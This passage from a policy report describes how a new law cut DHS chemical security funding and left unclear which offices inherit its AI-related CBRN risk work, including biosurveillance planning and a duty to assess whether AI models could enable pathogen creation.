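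The same law cut funding for chemical security. Callahan had wanted the expired chemical facility standards restored, but Congress removed the $24.7 million budget line that had paid for CISA's chemical inspectors. It also cut the agency's separate chemical security line from $25.9 million to $13.7 million. The cuts followed from the lapse of the standards, which had left inspectors with no rules to enforce, but they would make restoring the standards slower and more expensive.

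#### Who inherited the AI work

AI does not appear in the table of transfers. The department's Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans is the most natural office to take on the AI work, because it received CBRN risk assessment, in which DHS had said it would include AI. The new coordinator, funded from the same money, could also take it up, but Congress did not tell either of them to do so.

Elsewhere in the statement, the committees asked DHS for a briefing on its AI strategy and its new uses of AI, and for updates on border scanners that use AI to spot suspicious cargo. These requests all concern the department's own use of AI rather than what an attacker might do with it.

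The Science and Technology Directorate received most of the research, and the committees told it to plan the next generation of systems for detecting biological threats. Its plans have been the most ambitious so far. In September 2026 its officials said emerging technologies were forcing DHS to rethink how it detects biological agents, according to Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*. The directorate planned new sites for testing and evaluation, partnerships with industry and new posts to lead the work, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*. These plans fit the report's advice to improve detection, which would help against any pathogen, whether or not AI helped design it.

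Biden's October 2024 memorandum gave DHS a continuing duty to help judge whether an AI model could enable someone to make a pathogen, which is different work from detecting one. If the memorandum still applies, so does the duty, but Congress did not say which of CWMD's successors should carry it out.
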